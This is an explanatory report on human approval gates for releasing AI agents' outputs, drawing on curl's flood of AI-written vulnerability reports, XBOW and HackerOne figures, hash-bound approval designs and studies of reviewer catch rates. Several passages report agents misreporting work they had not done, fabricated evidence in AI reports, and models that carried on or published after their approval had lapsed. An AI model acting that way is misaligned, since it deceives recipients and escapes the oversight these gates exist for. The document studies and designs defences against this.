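Delay can be harmful, especially when the output is a warning. The security company VulnCheck raised this concern when more than 21,000 candidate flaws found by Anthropic were still waiting. It expected other researchers using AI to find many of the same flaws, and asked how many attackers would exploit before Anthropic got to them. Other people can make the same finding while it is kept private. For example, Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause of a serious PHP vulnerability on the same day in August, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026).

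The PHP case also shows how long delays can become. A developer had noticed signs of the problem in 2024, but work on a fix "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Most of that delay came after the project knew about the problem, when its developers could not agree on a fix. The case shows that leaving a flaw unfixed is dangerous, but a check that holds up a report for an hour or a day adds much less risk. The wait can be much longer if thousands of reports are queued, even when each check is short.

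Another objection is that most of what agents do needs no protection. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools that agents can use, 62.1% are in the lowest class, which covers read-only actions, and only 21.5% are in the highest, which includes disclosure to outsiders. But these labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, more ratings went up than down. The registry also counts tools, not how often agents use them.

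These figures are a good reason to let an agent read files without asking. They are less relevant to releases, because a check before release never interrupts the read-only steps. Of the 203 tools outside the lowest class, 115 are in the highest. Still, some releases are easy to repair. A maintainer can close a mistaken code contribution, and a colleague can ignore a withdrawn draft. If a mistake takes ten minutes to fix and happens rarely, spending ten minutes reviewing every output wastes time.

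Approval fatigue is probably the most important objection in practice, since a reviewer who has stopped paying attention adds work without adding much safety. A weak reviewer may even reduce safety if recipients check the report less carefully because they hear that a person approved it.

A good automated check also leaves fewer bad reports for a person to catch. In the invented example, if software first removes 89% of the bad reports and passes all the good ones, only about 0.7% of the remaining reports are bad. A reviewer who catches 90% of those saves about $13 per report, well below the $50 cost.

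### Which premises decide the matter

Both sides could accept the cost test and still disagree because they are thinking of different outputs and reviewers. The table varies one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

| Situation | Loss prevented per report | Cost of review per report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, catching 90% | $108 | $50 | Gains $58 |
| Weak reviewer, catching 13.6% | $16 | $50 | Loses $34 |
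| Weak reviewer, but a bad report costs $20,000 | $163 | $50 | Gains $113 |
| Careful reviewer, but review and delay cost $250 | $108 | $250 | Loses $142 |
| Careful reviewer who also rejects a tenth of good reports, worth $500 each | $108 | $97 | Gains $11 |
| Careful reviewer after the automated check | $13 | $50 | Loses $37 |

The size of the loss can matter more than the quality of the reviewer. Even a reviewer who misses most bad reports is worth having when releasing a single one costs $20,000, so evidence that reviewers are inattentive doesn't settle whether to review reports about unfixed flaws. It is a much stronger argument against reviewing routine, low-stakes outputs, where a weak reviewer can't prevent enough losses to cover the cost of the review.

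Irreversibility and dangerous detail both raise *L*. So does scale, if one approval covers a whole batch, because a single review protects against every copy of the error. Context mainly affects *c*, since a reviewer who can see the agent's evidence should catch more errors. The argument from delay depends on *D*, which is small for a research paper but could exceed everything else for a warning about a flaw that attackers are already using.

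## How often are agents' findings wrong, and who does the checking?

If an operator releases an agent's findings without checking them, the recipient has to check them, which can cost far more than producing them did. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting through them, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, cost $128,000 before any fixes. Someone who sends such findings to an outside project pays for the scan but not the sorting.

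The more findings are wrong, the more of the recipient's work is wasted. Daniel Stenberg has published unusually detailed figures on this for curl, the open-source program he founded and still leads. Curl transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

### The end of curl's bounty programme

From April 2019, curl paid people who reported security flaws, with rewards of up to $10,000. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In its earlier years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025.

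Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) put the share of "AI slop" (worthless machine-written reports) at about 20% of submissions, which leaves roughly three-quarters that were neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who sent those reports, but that its use was harder to detect.

Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team checked each report, and each spent half an hour to three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. One in twenty reports described a real vulnerability, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

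Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts one of Stenberg's favourite examples, a May 2025 report about how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the debugger output was fabricated, and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl. The sender could have discovered that the function was missing by searching the source code for its name. Instead, Stenberg spent what he called far too much time on the report.

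The curl project tried several ways to deter bad reports. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public ridicule worked a little better. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026, bringing the year's total to twenty. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. At the end of the month, curl stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

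Curl may have been unusually unlucky. HackerOne, which handled its reports, compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports to those projects had stayed flat or fallen slightly, while curl's had risen sharply.

### Good reports in the same months

Stenberg was also getting excellent reports from people using AI. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent curl what he considers the project's first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report. The following month, a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg writes that the project made about 50 fixes from that list and that remarkably few entries were complete false positives. In his weekly email of December 13, 2025, he wrote that two of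 the six reports curl received through HackerOne that week were clearly slop, but that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities curl was then preparing to publish.

The difference came partly from the tools and partly from how people presented the results. Rogers offered the project a list of *potential* issues. Curl's maintainers fixed about a quarter of them and were content, though they dismissed many others as too minor to bother with. If Rogers had submitted all 200 as separate vulnerabilities and asked for a reward for each, the same list would have looked like a flood of bad reports.

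### Fewer false reports, but more work

The number of reports fell in February 2026, after the bounty ended. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of submissions were again real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have helped, but according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better tools, because maintainers of many other projects had noticed the same change. However, ITPro reported that Google paused its bounty for open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid.

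Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. Maintainers can throw away a report once they recognise it as nonsense, but a plausible, detailed one can take hours or days to assess. They can't ignore such reports either. Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop* that refusing to read about real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave curl's users exposed.

In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on security reports, which by then averaged more than one a day. The project stopped accepting them during July 2026 so its maintainers could rest. About ten a day arrived for a time in October, according to his weekly email of October 24, 2026.

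That month curl decided to handle all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw. The volume of reports had therefore led curl to give up some of the protection that private disclosure is meant to provide, even though most were accurate.

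The reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, show how much reports from one source can vary. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it "high", a rating it had given only twice since 2021. Stenberg called the report and its demonstration awesome.

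Curl then joined the service, and on November 5 it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often called bugs vulnerabilities. The confirmation rate was also low partly because curl had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity level. Eleven of the problems were still unfixed on November 18. When the scanner sent 25 more findings in early December, the team postponed them until after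 its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026.

The curl project had asked for these reports, and Stenberg thinks other people would probably have reported the same problems anyway, so a reviewer at Anthropic could have spared the maintainers only some of this work. In May, for example, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which curl's team spent hours reducing to one. Three of the other four were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, so the sender could have ruled them out by reading it.

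It is harder for an outsider, even an expert, to decide whether a bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability. In June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues, and Stenberg counted one of them as a confirmed vulnerability in his weekly email of June 12, 2026.

Stenberg therefore asks reporters for things they can supply without knowing curl well. A person should write the first paragraph and explain the problem briefly. He argues that someone who can't do that doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. The report should also include a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the problem. The team needs one to test its fix, so if the reporter leaves it out, the team has to write it.

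### HackerOne's account of its own year

HackerOne runs bounty programmes for many organisations, so its figures cover much more than one project. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company received 130% more submissions in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 22% more than in the second quarter. Lee, its head of operations, says the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving but doesn't give the ratio. HackerOne has a commercial interest in showing its customers that it can cope.

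Between July and September, HackerOne began requiring people to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme. This should make it harder for banned reporters to return under new names, as they had done after curl banned them. The company also hired more people to sort reports and gave part of the job to its own agents, which now process nearly half of all submissions and close those that are clearly spam, duplicates or otherwise not worth pursuing.

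Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simple verdicts, but he publishes no error rates. If a reporter comments on an automatic closure, a person looks at the report again. This safeguard works only if the reporter notices the mistake and objects, so a report of a real vulnerability could stay closed because the reporter had already moved on to the next one.

In Lee's timeline, January 2026 is the "human-only submission era" and AI-driven volume arrives in February. The February surge may well be real, but curl had already been receiving AI-written reports through HackerOne throughout 2025.

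### XBOW's submissions in 2025

At curl, it is often unclear how carefully a sender checked a report. The checking is clearer at the security company XBOW, whose agent reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in 2025, competing against thousands of human researchers. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports that the agent made nearly 1,060 submissions. Automated validators tested the findings first, and the company's security team then reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

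The organisations that received the reports had reached a decision on 886 of them:

| Outcome | Reports | Share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved: the organisation fixed the flaw | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged: it acknowledged the flaw, mostly without fixing it | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate: someone had already reported it | 208 | 23% |
| Informative: it saw no need to act | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |

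Recipients resolved or triaged 433 reports (49%). The rest had passed an automated test and a human review, but recipients had little use for them.

XBOW's reviewers were not necessarily careless, because a duplicate can describe a real flaw and a reviewer can't see what other researchers have reported privately. Many of the informative reports described kinds of flaw that the programme had excluded. The reviewers could have caught those by comparing each report with the programme's rules, although XBOW found that some rules were hard for software to read. One programme removed XBOW because it did not allow automatic scanners.

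XBOW's figures contradict its statement that programme owners confirmed "every submission" as a real, actionable security issue. That could be true of the 433 resolved and triaged reports, but not of the 36 classed as not applicable. XBOW's team closed most of those 36 itself, apparently having changed its mind after approving them.

These results are mainly of historical interest because agents have improved a great deal since 2025. They are also hard to judge because XBOW gives no figures for human researchers in the same programmes. But better agents would not prevent duplicates. When many people run similar tools on the same software, a reviewer can approve a valid finding that five others have already sent.

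### Agent-written papers in peer review

When an agent writes a scientific paper, much of the checking falls to peer reviewers, researchers who usually work unpaid. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system that comes up with research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. The developers had agreed beforehand with the organisers and the conference's leadership to withdraw any that were accepted.

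One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the developers had not withdrawn it. The agreement to withdraw meant that a machine could pass peer review without adding an unsupervised paper to the scientific record. The reviewers still had to read all three papers, so it saved them no time.

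The developers also assessed the three papers themselves and judged only one good enough for the workshop, the same one the reviewers chose. If the developers made that judgment without knowing the scores, they could have made it before submitting and sent only that paper. But reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so a paper can get good scores and still report a wrong result.

The 2025 conference Agents4Science tried using AI for the first round of checking. It accepted only papers with an AI as the main author and required the human co-authors to disclose how much of the work AI had done. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. Three AI reviewers then assessed each of the remaining 253. Human experts read only the 79 with the highest scores, and the committee accepted 48. This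 spared human experts from reading about two-thirds of the complete papers, but nobody knows how many good ones the AI reviewers screened out.

ArXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried to make authors do the checking. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said that authors will receive a one-year ban if a paper they submit contains clear evidence that they did not check AI-generated text. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. His examples of such evidence, which Research Information quotes, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks offering to make changes. Tay notes that Dietterich announced this in a thread on the social network X, not on a formal arXiv page, and that authors may still use AI tools.

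The ban gives authors a reason to check their papers before they submit, but somebody at arXiv still has to find the evidence when they don't. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The ban also targets the mistakes that are easiest to prove, so an author who removes the chatbot's remarks and corrects the references could still post a paper whose main result is false.

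### Counting invented references

Invented references are much easier to count than false results, because it is possible to check whether a cited paper exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies. Topaz and colleagues found that about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 had at least one fabricated reference, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in four large collections of papers during 2025.

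Studies of single fields find the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references at the SIGCSE conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

These studies cover the scientific literature as a whole, most of which has human authors. They show how often people let through material invented by AI, not how often agents produce it. Every invented reference in a published paper got past the paper's authors, and past the reviewers too if the paper was peer reviewed.

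Checking for invented references takes human work as well. For *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand against a strict standard of proof and classed only 30 as invented. An editor who rejected every paper that a similar screen flagged would probably turn away many honest authors.

### Why the rates do not combine

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would not give a meaningful error rate for agents. Even the success rate of the 45 scanner findings at curl depends on the definition. It is 11% if a finding has to be a vulnerability, as the email claimed, and 91% if it only has to be a real problem. The outside firms that confirmed 94.2% of Anthropic's candidates were judging whether each flaw was real, so their figure may be more comparable to curl's 91% than to its 11%.

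The studies also start counting at different points. XBOW's figures include only findings that had passed its validators and its staff, while curl's 2025 figures include whatever strangers sent. Adding the 433 successes among XBOW's 886 reports to the 5 among curl's 45 gives a combined rate of 47%, which is close to XBOW's own rate only because XBOW sent far more reports. That rate would badly mislead a maintainer at curl. The figures for references count papers with at least one invented citation, so a rate of one in 277 doesn't show whether the other 276 papers are correct.

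Rates also go out of date quickly. The share of reports to curl that proved to be vulnerabilities roughly tripled between 2025 and April 2026, and the curl project judged the reports throughout.

To apply the cost test from the previous section, an operator therefore has to estimate *p*, the chance that an output is bad, from its own recent releases to similar recipients. It should also judge those outputs by the recipient's standard. If it asks only whether its agent found a real problem, it could count 41 of the 45 curl reports as successes, even though the findings were so trivial that Stenberg was considering leaving the programme.

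## How does an approval gate work, step by step?

An approval gate divides a release between two programs. The agent writes the message but cannot send it. A release service sends it only after a person approves it or a rule that a person set in advance allows it.

In the image library example, a researcher has confirmed the flaw, and the agent has drafted an email to the maintainers. The email now has to pass through the gate.

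### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A program needs credentials, such as a password or an access key, to send email or post on a website. The company keeps the credentials for its outgoing mail in the release service, where the agent cannot read them. The agent saves its drafts to a folder, and the release service collects them.

Agents also have to log in to other services while they work. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in cloud systems, is given a stand-in for each credential. When one of the agent's tools makes a request, a program outside the agent's machine checks the stand-in and adds the real credential before sending the request on. Each stand-in works once, for one operation at one destination, so a stand-in that allows an update to one code project can't be used for another.

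*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Agents refer to secrets only by name, and a separate computer that they cannot log in to decides what they may do. Both designs follow from the rule that a gate fails if the agent can reach whatever enforces it.

### The package

The agent submits the output together with what a reviewer needs to judge it. For the image library, the package might look like this:

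| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact output | The final email, with the image that causes the crash attached |
| Destination | The project's private security address, and the account that will send the email |
| Evidence | The library version, the validator's records of both crashes, the researcher's notes |
| Known doubts | Nobody has tested the flaw on Windows, and it resembles a bug the maintainers closed last year |
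| Origin | The agent's instructions, the model and version, the tools it had, the number of attempts |
| Other releases | Two more reports are waiting to go to the same maintainers |

The package contains the email itself rather than a summary. Agents sometimes report work they have not done, so the release software should fill in whatever it can find out directly, such as the test records and the number of waiting reports.

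The entries under "Origin" come largely from *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, a blog post from the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The post says people who find flaws with AI should send maintainers the prompt, the model's name and version, the material the model could see and the exact version of the code. They should also state which tools the agent could use, how many runs and retries it took, and whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning. The post treats the agent's polished report as secondary because such reports can omit failed attempts and present guesses as facts. The prompt can show whether someone asked for exploitable flaws or for anything alarming enough to earn a bounty.

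This information is useful, and the operator's reviewer should see it before any maintainer does. But the post probably overstates the prompt's importance. A prompt shows how a search began, and a careless prompt can still lead to a real flaw. The reproducer that Stenberg asks for is better evidence that the flaw exists. A reviewer with ten minutes should run it first, then read the prompt if something looks odd.

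### Refuse, release or hold

Automated rules check the package before any person does. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, a request goes ahead if it matches a permission marked as automatic and waits for a person if it matches one marked for confirmation. The software blocks everything else, including requests that rely on an expired permission or use an unrecognised tool. Engineers who build a gate this way list what the agent may do, so the gate blocks any case they did not anticipate.

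A rule can also attach conditions to a decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which each evaluation returns a decision and a set of obligations, such as getting a person's approval or notifying someone.

The security company might refuse any message that contains something resembling a password, release status notes to its own bug tracker, and hold everything addressed to an outsider. The email to the maintainers therefore waits for a reviewer, who has four options:

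- **Approve** the email as it stands.
- **Edit** it. The edited email is a new output, so the automated rules check it again and the reviewer approves the final version.
- **Reject** it and give a reason, so that the agent does not submit the same email tomorrow.
- **Ask for more evidence**, such as a test on Windows. The email stays on hold until the agent submits a new package.

### Approving one exact message

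Suppose the reviewer approves the email at 10:00 and the agent rewrites a paragraph at 10:05. Nobody has approved the new paragraph, so the release service needs a way to detect that the text has changed.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. The gate calculates a hash from the email, its attachments, the destination and the sending account, and stores that hash with the approval. Just before sending, the release service calculates the hash again. If the two hashes differ, it doesn't send the email. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes using the same comparison to prove later that nobody has altered a record.

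The hash has to include the destination because the same text can be safe in one place and harmful in another. If it covered only the text, an approval to send the text to the project's private security address would also be valid for its public mailing list.

The design in *ZeroGate* (2026) puts the fields of a request into a fixed order before calculating the hash, because the same information in a different order would produce a different hash. It then adds a digital signature so that other software can check who issued the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) shows the approver the same content that the approval will cover, so a person cannot approve a summary that differs from what goes out.

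An approval can also include proof of who gave it. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the approver signs a hash of the proposed action with a passkey, a login credential that people unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The signed record shows whether a person approved the specific action or it only fell within the agent's general permission.

Some requests contain parts that change for harmless reasons, so an exact match is impractical. For agents that make payments in a browser, *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) records only the recipient and the amount at approval and compares them with the outgoing request. That works for a payment because those two facts matter most. In an email, any sentence could matter, so the hash should cover the whole message.

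*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

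### Why approvals expire

A matching hash proves that the message is the same, but circumstances may have changed since the reviewer approved it. The maintainers might have fixed the flaw overnight, or a client might have withdrawn permission to share the finding. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions*, someone approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor. The old approval no longer authorises the payment, even though the invoice is unchanged.

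The simplest protection is a time limit. If the approval expires after 24 hours, a forgotten email cannot go out a month later. But the facts can change within an hour, so the release service should also recheck any fact that software can look up just before sending. For the image library, it could check that the latest version still crashes and that the approver still has authority to approve.

These checks must all concern the same approval. If a reviewer approved version 7 of a report and the agent has since produced version 8, the approval does not cover version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires one complete set of valid evidence for the exact action, and does not allow a current fact from one approval to fill a gap in another.

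An approval should also work only once. Otherwise a fault in the release service could send the maintainers the same report five times. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, an approval counts as used from the moment the software claims it, even if the system then crashes. Someone may then have to check whether the email went out and, if it didn't, approve it again, but avoiding duplicates is worth that small amount of extra work.

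### Why silence means hold

A gate could send the email after 24 hours unless somebody objected. This would keep work moving, but the reviewer would be monitoring the agent rather than approving its releases, since the email would go out even if the reviewer was ill or had missed the notification.

If no one responds, the email therefore has to stay on hold, even when the software fails. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a business system that saves pending approvals to permanent storage, so a restart does not lose them or let the actions proceed. *Mandato* applies the same principle to withdrawn permissions. The software refuses a request if its list of withdrawals is too old.

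Holding an urgent warning for approval can do harm. A timer can help by alerting a deputy after one hour and a third person after two, but it should never release the message by itself.

### Sorting releases by risk

If the company held every internal note as strictly as a public flaw report, its reviewers would spend most of their time on notes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that an action may need extra review when it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. For releases, the corresponding questions are who will receive the output, how sensitive it is and whether anyone can reverse the release. The security company might use these tiers:

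| Release | Reversibility | Audience | Sensitivity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status note in the team's own tracker | Easy to delete | A few colleagues | Low | Rules release it, and someone samples the notes later |
| Technical advice on a company forum | Staff may act on it before anyone corrects it | All staff | Low to medium | The person who set the task approves it |
| Report of an ordinary bug to an outside project | The project can close it, but has already spent time on it | Maintainers and the public | Low | One reviewer approves it |
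| Private report of an unfixed flaw | Irreversible | A few maintainers | High | A researcher confirms the flaw, and an approver checks the address and timing |
| Public report with technical details of a flaw | Irreversible | Anyone, including attackers | High until users install the fix | Two people approve it, and the service checks on the day that the fix is available |

The worst answer should usually decide the tier, because averaging can hide a serious risk. Pan and Hou use a weighted score for tasks such as changing staff schedules. It gives 35% of the weight to the type of operation, 25% to the number of affected items, 25% to whether the task crosses organisational boundaries, and 15% to the recent failure rate of similar tasks. If sending one email counts as a single change, it scores only about 0.5, even when it crosses a boundary and every similar task has recently failed. The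 strictest tier begins above 0.60, so an email that reveals an unfixed flaw would not reach it, although it could do more damage than a thousand wrong schedules.

Under one of Pan and Hou's rules, the system moves a task to a stricter tier if it turns out to be riskier than expected, and the agent doing the work cannot move it back. This rule also works well for releases.

An operator can also lower the risk by having the agent release its work as a proposal. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that agents propose changes to computer systems in a form that people can review and reverse, instead of making them directly. Similarly, an agent can offer a maintainer a suggested fix that the maintainer is free to ignore.

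### Batches and standing approvals

In the post *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a frustrated ChatGPT user asks OpenAI for fewer interruptions. The user says that ChatGPT requests confirmation for every small edit to project records in Notion, an app for notes and planning, and that they approve them all. They propose options such as allowing bulk edits for 30 minutes or always allowing edits to selected pages. That seems sensible for minor changes to the user's own records, which they can usually correct.

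Approval for a batch of outgoing messages should cover a fixed list, with one hash calculated from every message and every recipient. If the agent adds a 301st email to a batch of 300, the hash changes and the batch needs a new approval. The reviewer may still have read only a sample of the messages before approving them.

A standing approval covers messages that the agent has not written yet, so a hash cannot protect it. The operator has to limit it in other ways, for instance to ten messages a day to named recipients for one month. *Agent Authenticator* does this with a signed statement that lists which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions still need fresh approval, and when the statement expires. A standing approval would suit a daily status note but would be reckless for reports of unfixed flaws, because each report needs a separate decision about timing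 and recipients.

### Second approvers

A second approver is most useful when they check something the first does not. One person can rerun the test while the other confirms the address, the date and the client's consent. If both skim the same summary, each may assume the other has read the evidence. If misuse is a concern, the person running the agent should not be able to choose the second approver.

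The software has to confirm that the approvals come from two different people and cover the same hash. If the second approver corrects a sentence, the first approval lapses and the first approver has to review the new version. This is annoying when the only change is a comma, but the software cannot distinguish a harmless edit from one that changes the meaning.

### Recall after release

xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, a guide to the company's agent, warns that an approval controls a proposed action and does not reverse completed work. The last chance to stop an email is just before the release service sends it. A short delay after approval, perhaps ten minutes, would give the approver time to notice a mistake and cancel.

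If the release service has already sent part of a batch, it should be able to stop the rest immediately. It should also record who received which version, so that a correction reaches the same people. If the company had sent the flaw report to a public mailing list by mistake, it would have to warn the maintainers at once that the details were public.

### What consumer agents hold for approval

Muse and Dots, the personal agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2026, already use parts of this design. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It can use the person's passwords and payment details without seeing them. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve any Muse action that reaches the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports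 that the Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, the same three results as in *Mandato*.

Muse's users can grant permission for one task, service, transaction or period of time. For email, they choose whether Muse may only read messages or also send them. Meta executives told Axios that they were mindful of approval fatigue, so Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

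Dots have built-in rules for when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. When a Dot does background research that nobody requested, its tools are read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything in the user's apps. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

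OpenAI's clearest rule covers purchases. In November it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay with a stored card. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user must approve each purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. This rule may loosen, as Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance.

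OpenAI is less definite about email. It says that sending an email, message, comment or invitation may need additional review, which is weaker than a promise to hold every one. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling the Dot never to send a message until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients, and that approving one message does not cover later ones. This is very close to approval by hash, but a rule given to an agent in words may depend on the agent obeying it.

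OpenAI has also been reducing how often its Dots agent asks for permission. Alexander Embiricos, who leads its product team for businesses, said in October that people had criticised the cautious initial settings because Dots asked constantly (Chaco Prensa, *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots*, 2026). By December, the company said that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, but still checked before important actions (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026).

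Workplace agents tend to require approval for whole classes of action. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* states that its agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that any action that can change data requires human approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change that setting. xAI advises Grok Bot users to state in each request where the agent must stop, and its suggested limits include sending messages and publishing content.

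### Which designs have been tried

Some of the published designs are only proposals. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements but lists those that others would need to make. Raghav and colleagues describe a method for evaluating their architecture. By contrast, *ZeroGate* has working code for its signed approvals, and *Beyond Approved Actions* and *The Verifiable Action Card* report experiments.

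Santos-Grueiro tested five AI models on tasks whose instructions stated the approval rule. When an approval lapsed and nobody told the models, all five usually completed the task anyway, even where they could have looked up the change. This is strong evidence that the release service, not the agent, should check whether an approval is still valid.

In another test, agents fixed bugs in software and then tried to publish the result after losing their approval. A publishing service that checked only whether the software had changed let all twelve releases through, while the protected service blocked them all. In eleven cases the agents published to a test site instead, which their instructions allowed. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay at a gate comes from waiting for a person. The results depend on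 every release passing through the protected service and on the operator having listed every fact that matters.

Two designs have been in daily use. In one, Microsoft lets its agent read freely, requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions. After a year of running the agent, Microsoft considers this safe but too blunt, because a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". It is working on an automated check that would let low-risk changes through without approval, and says it still finds gaps in its enforcement.

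Pan and Hou report that their system completed 88.9% of tasks and made unreviewed risky errors in 0.5%. They found it as safe as running the full set of checks on every task, while taking 46.8% less time and costing 58.2% less. These figures come from the system's designers. Another AI model also does much of the reviewing, and people confirm only the riskier actions, so the figures provide little evidence of how well a human reviewer would do.

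## Do human reviewers catch bad outputs?

Whether human approval is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of bad outputs reviewers catch. In tests of people supervising agents, that share has ranged from under 10% to about two-thirds. People caught the least when they had other work to do and more when judging the agent was their main task. This matters because an operator can make approval either a side task or the reviewer's main job.

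### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

For its August 2026 study of dangerous commands, Anthropic recruited 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers coded with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

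The testers' catch rate of 13.6% came from 143 commands stopped, and the automated classifier's 89% from 937. The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
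| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

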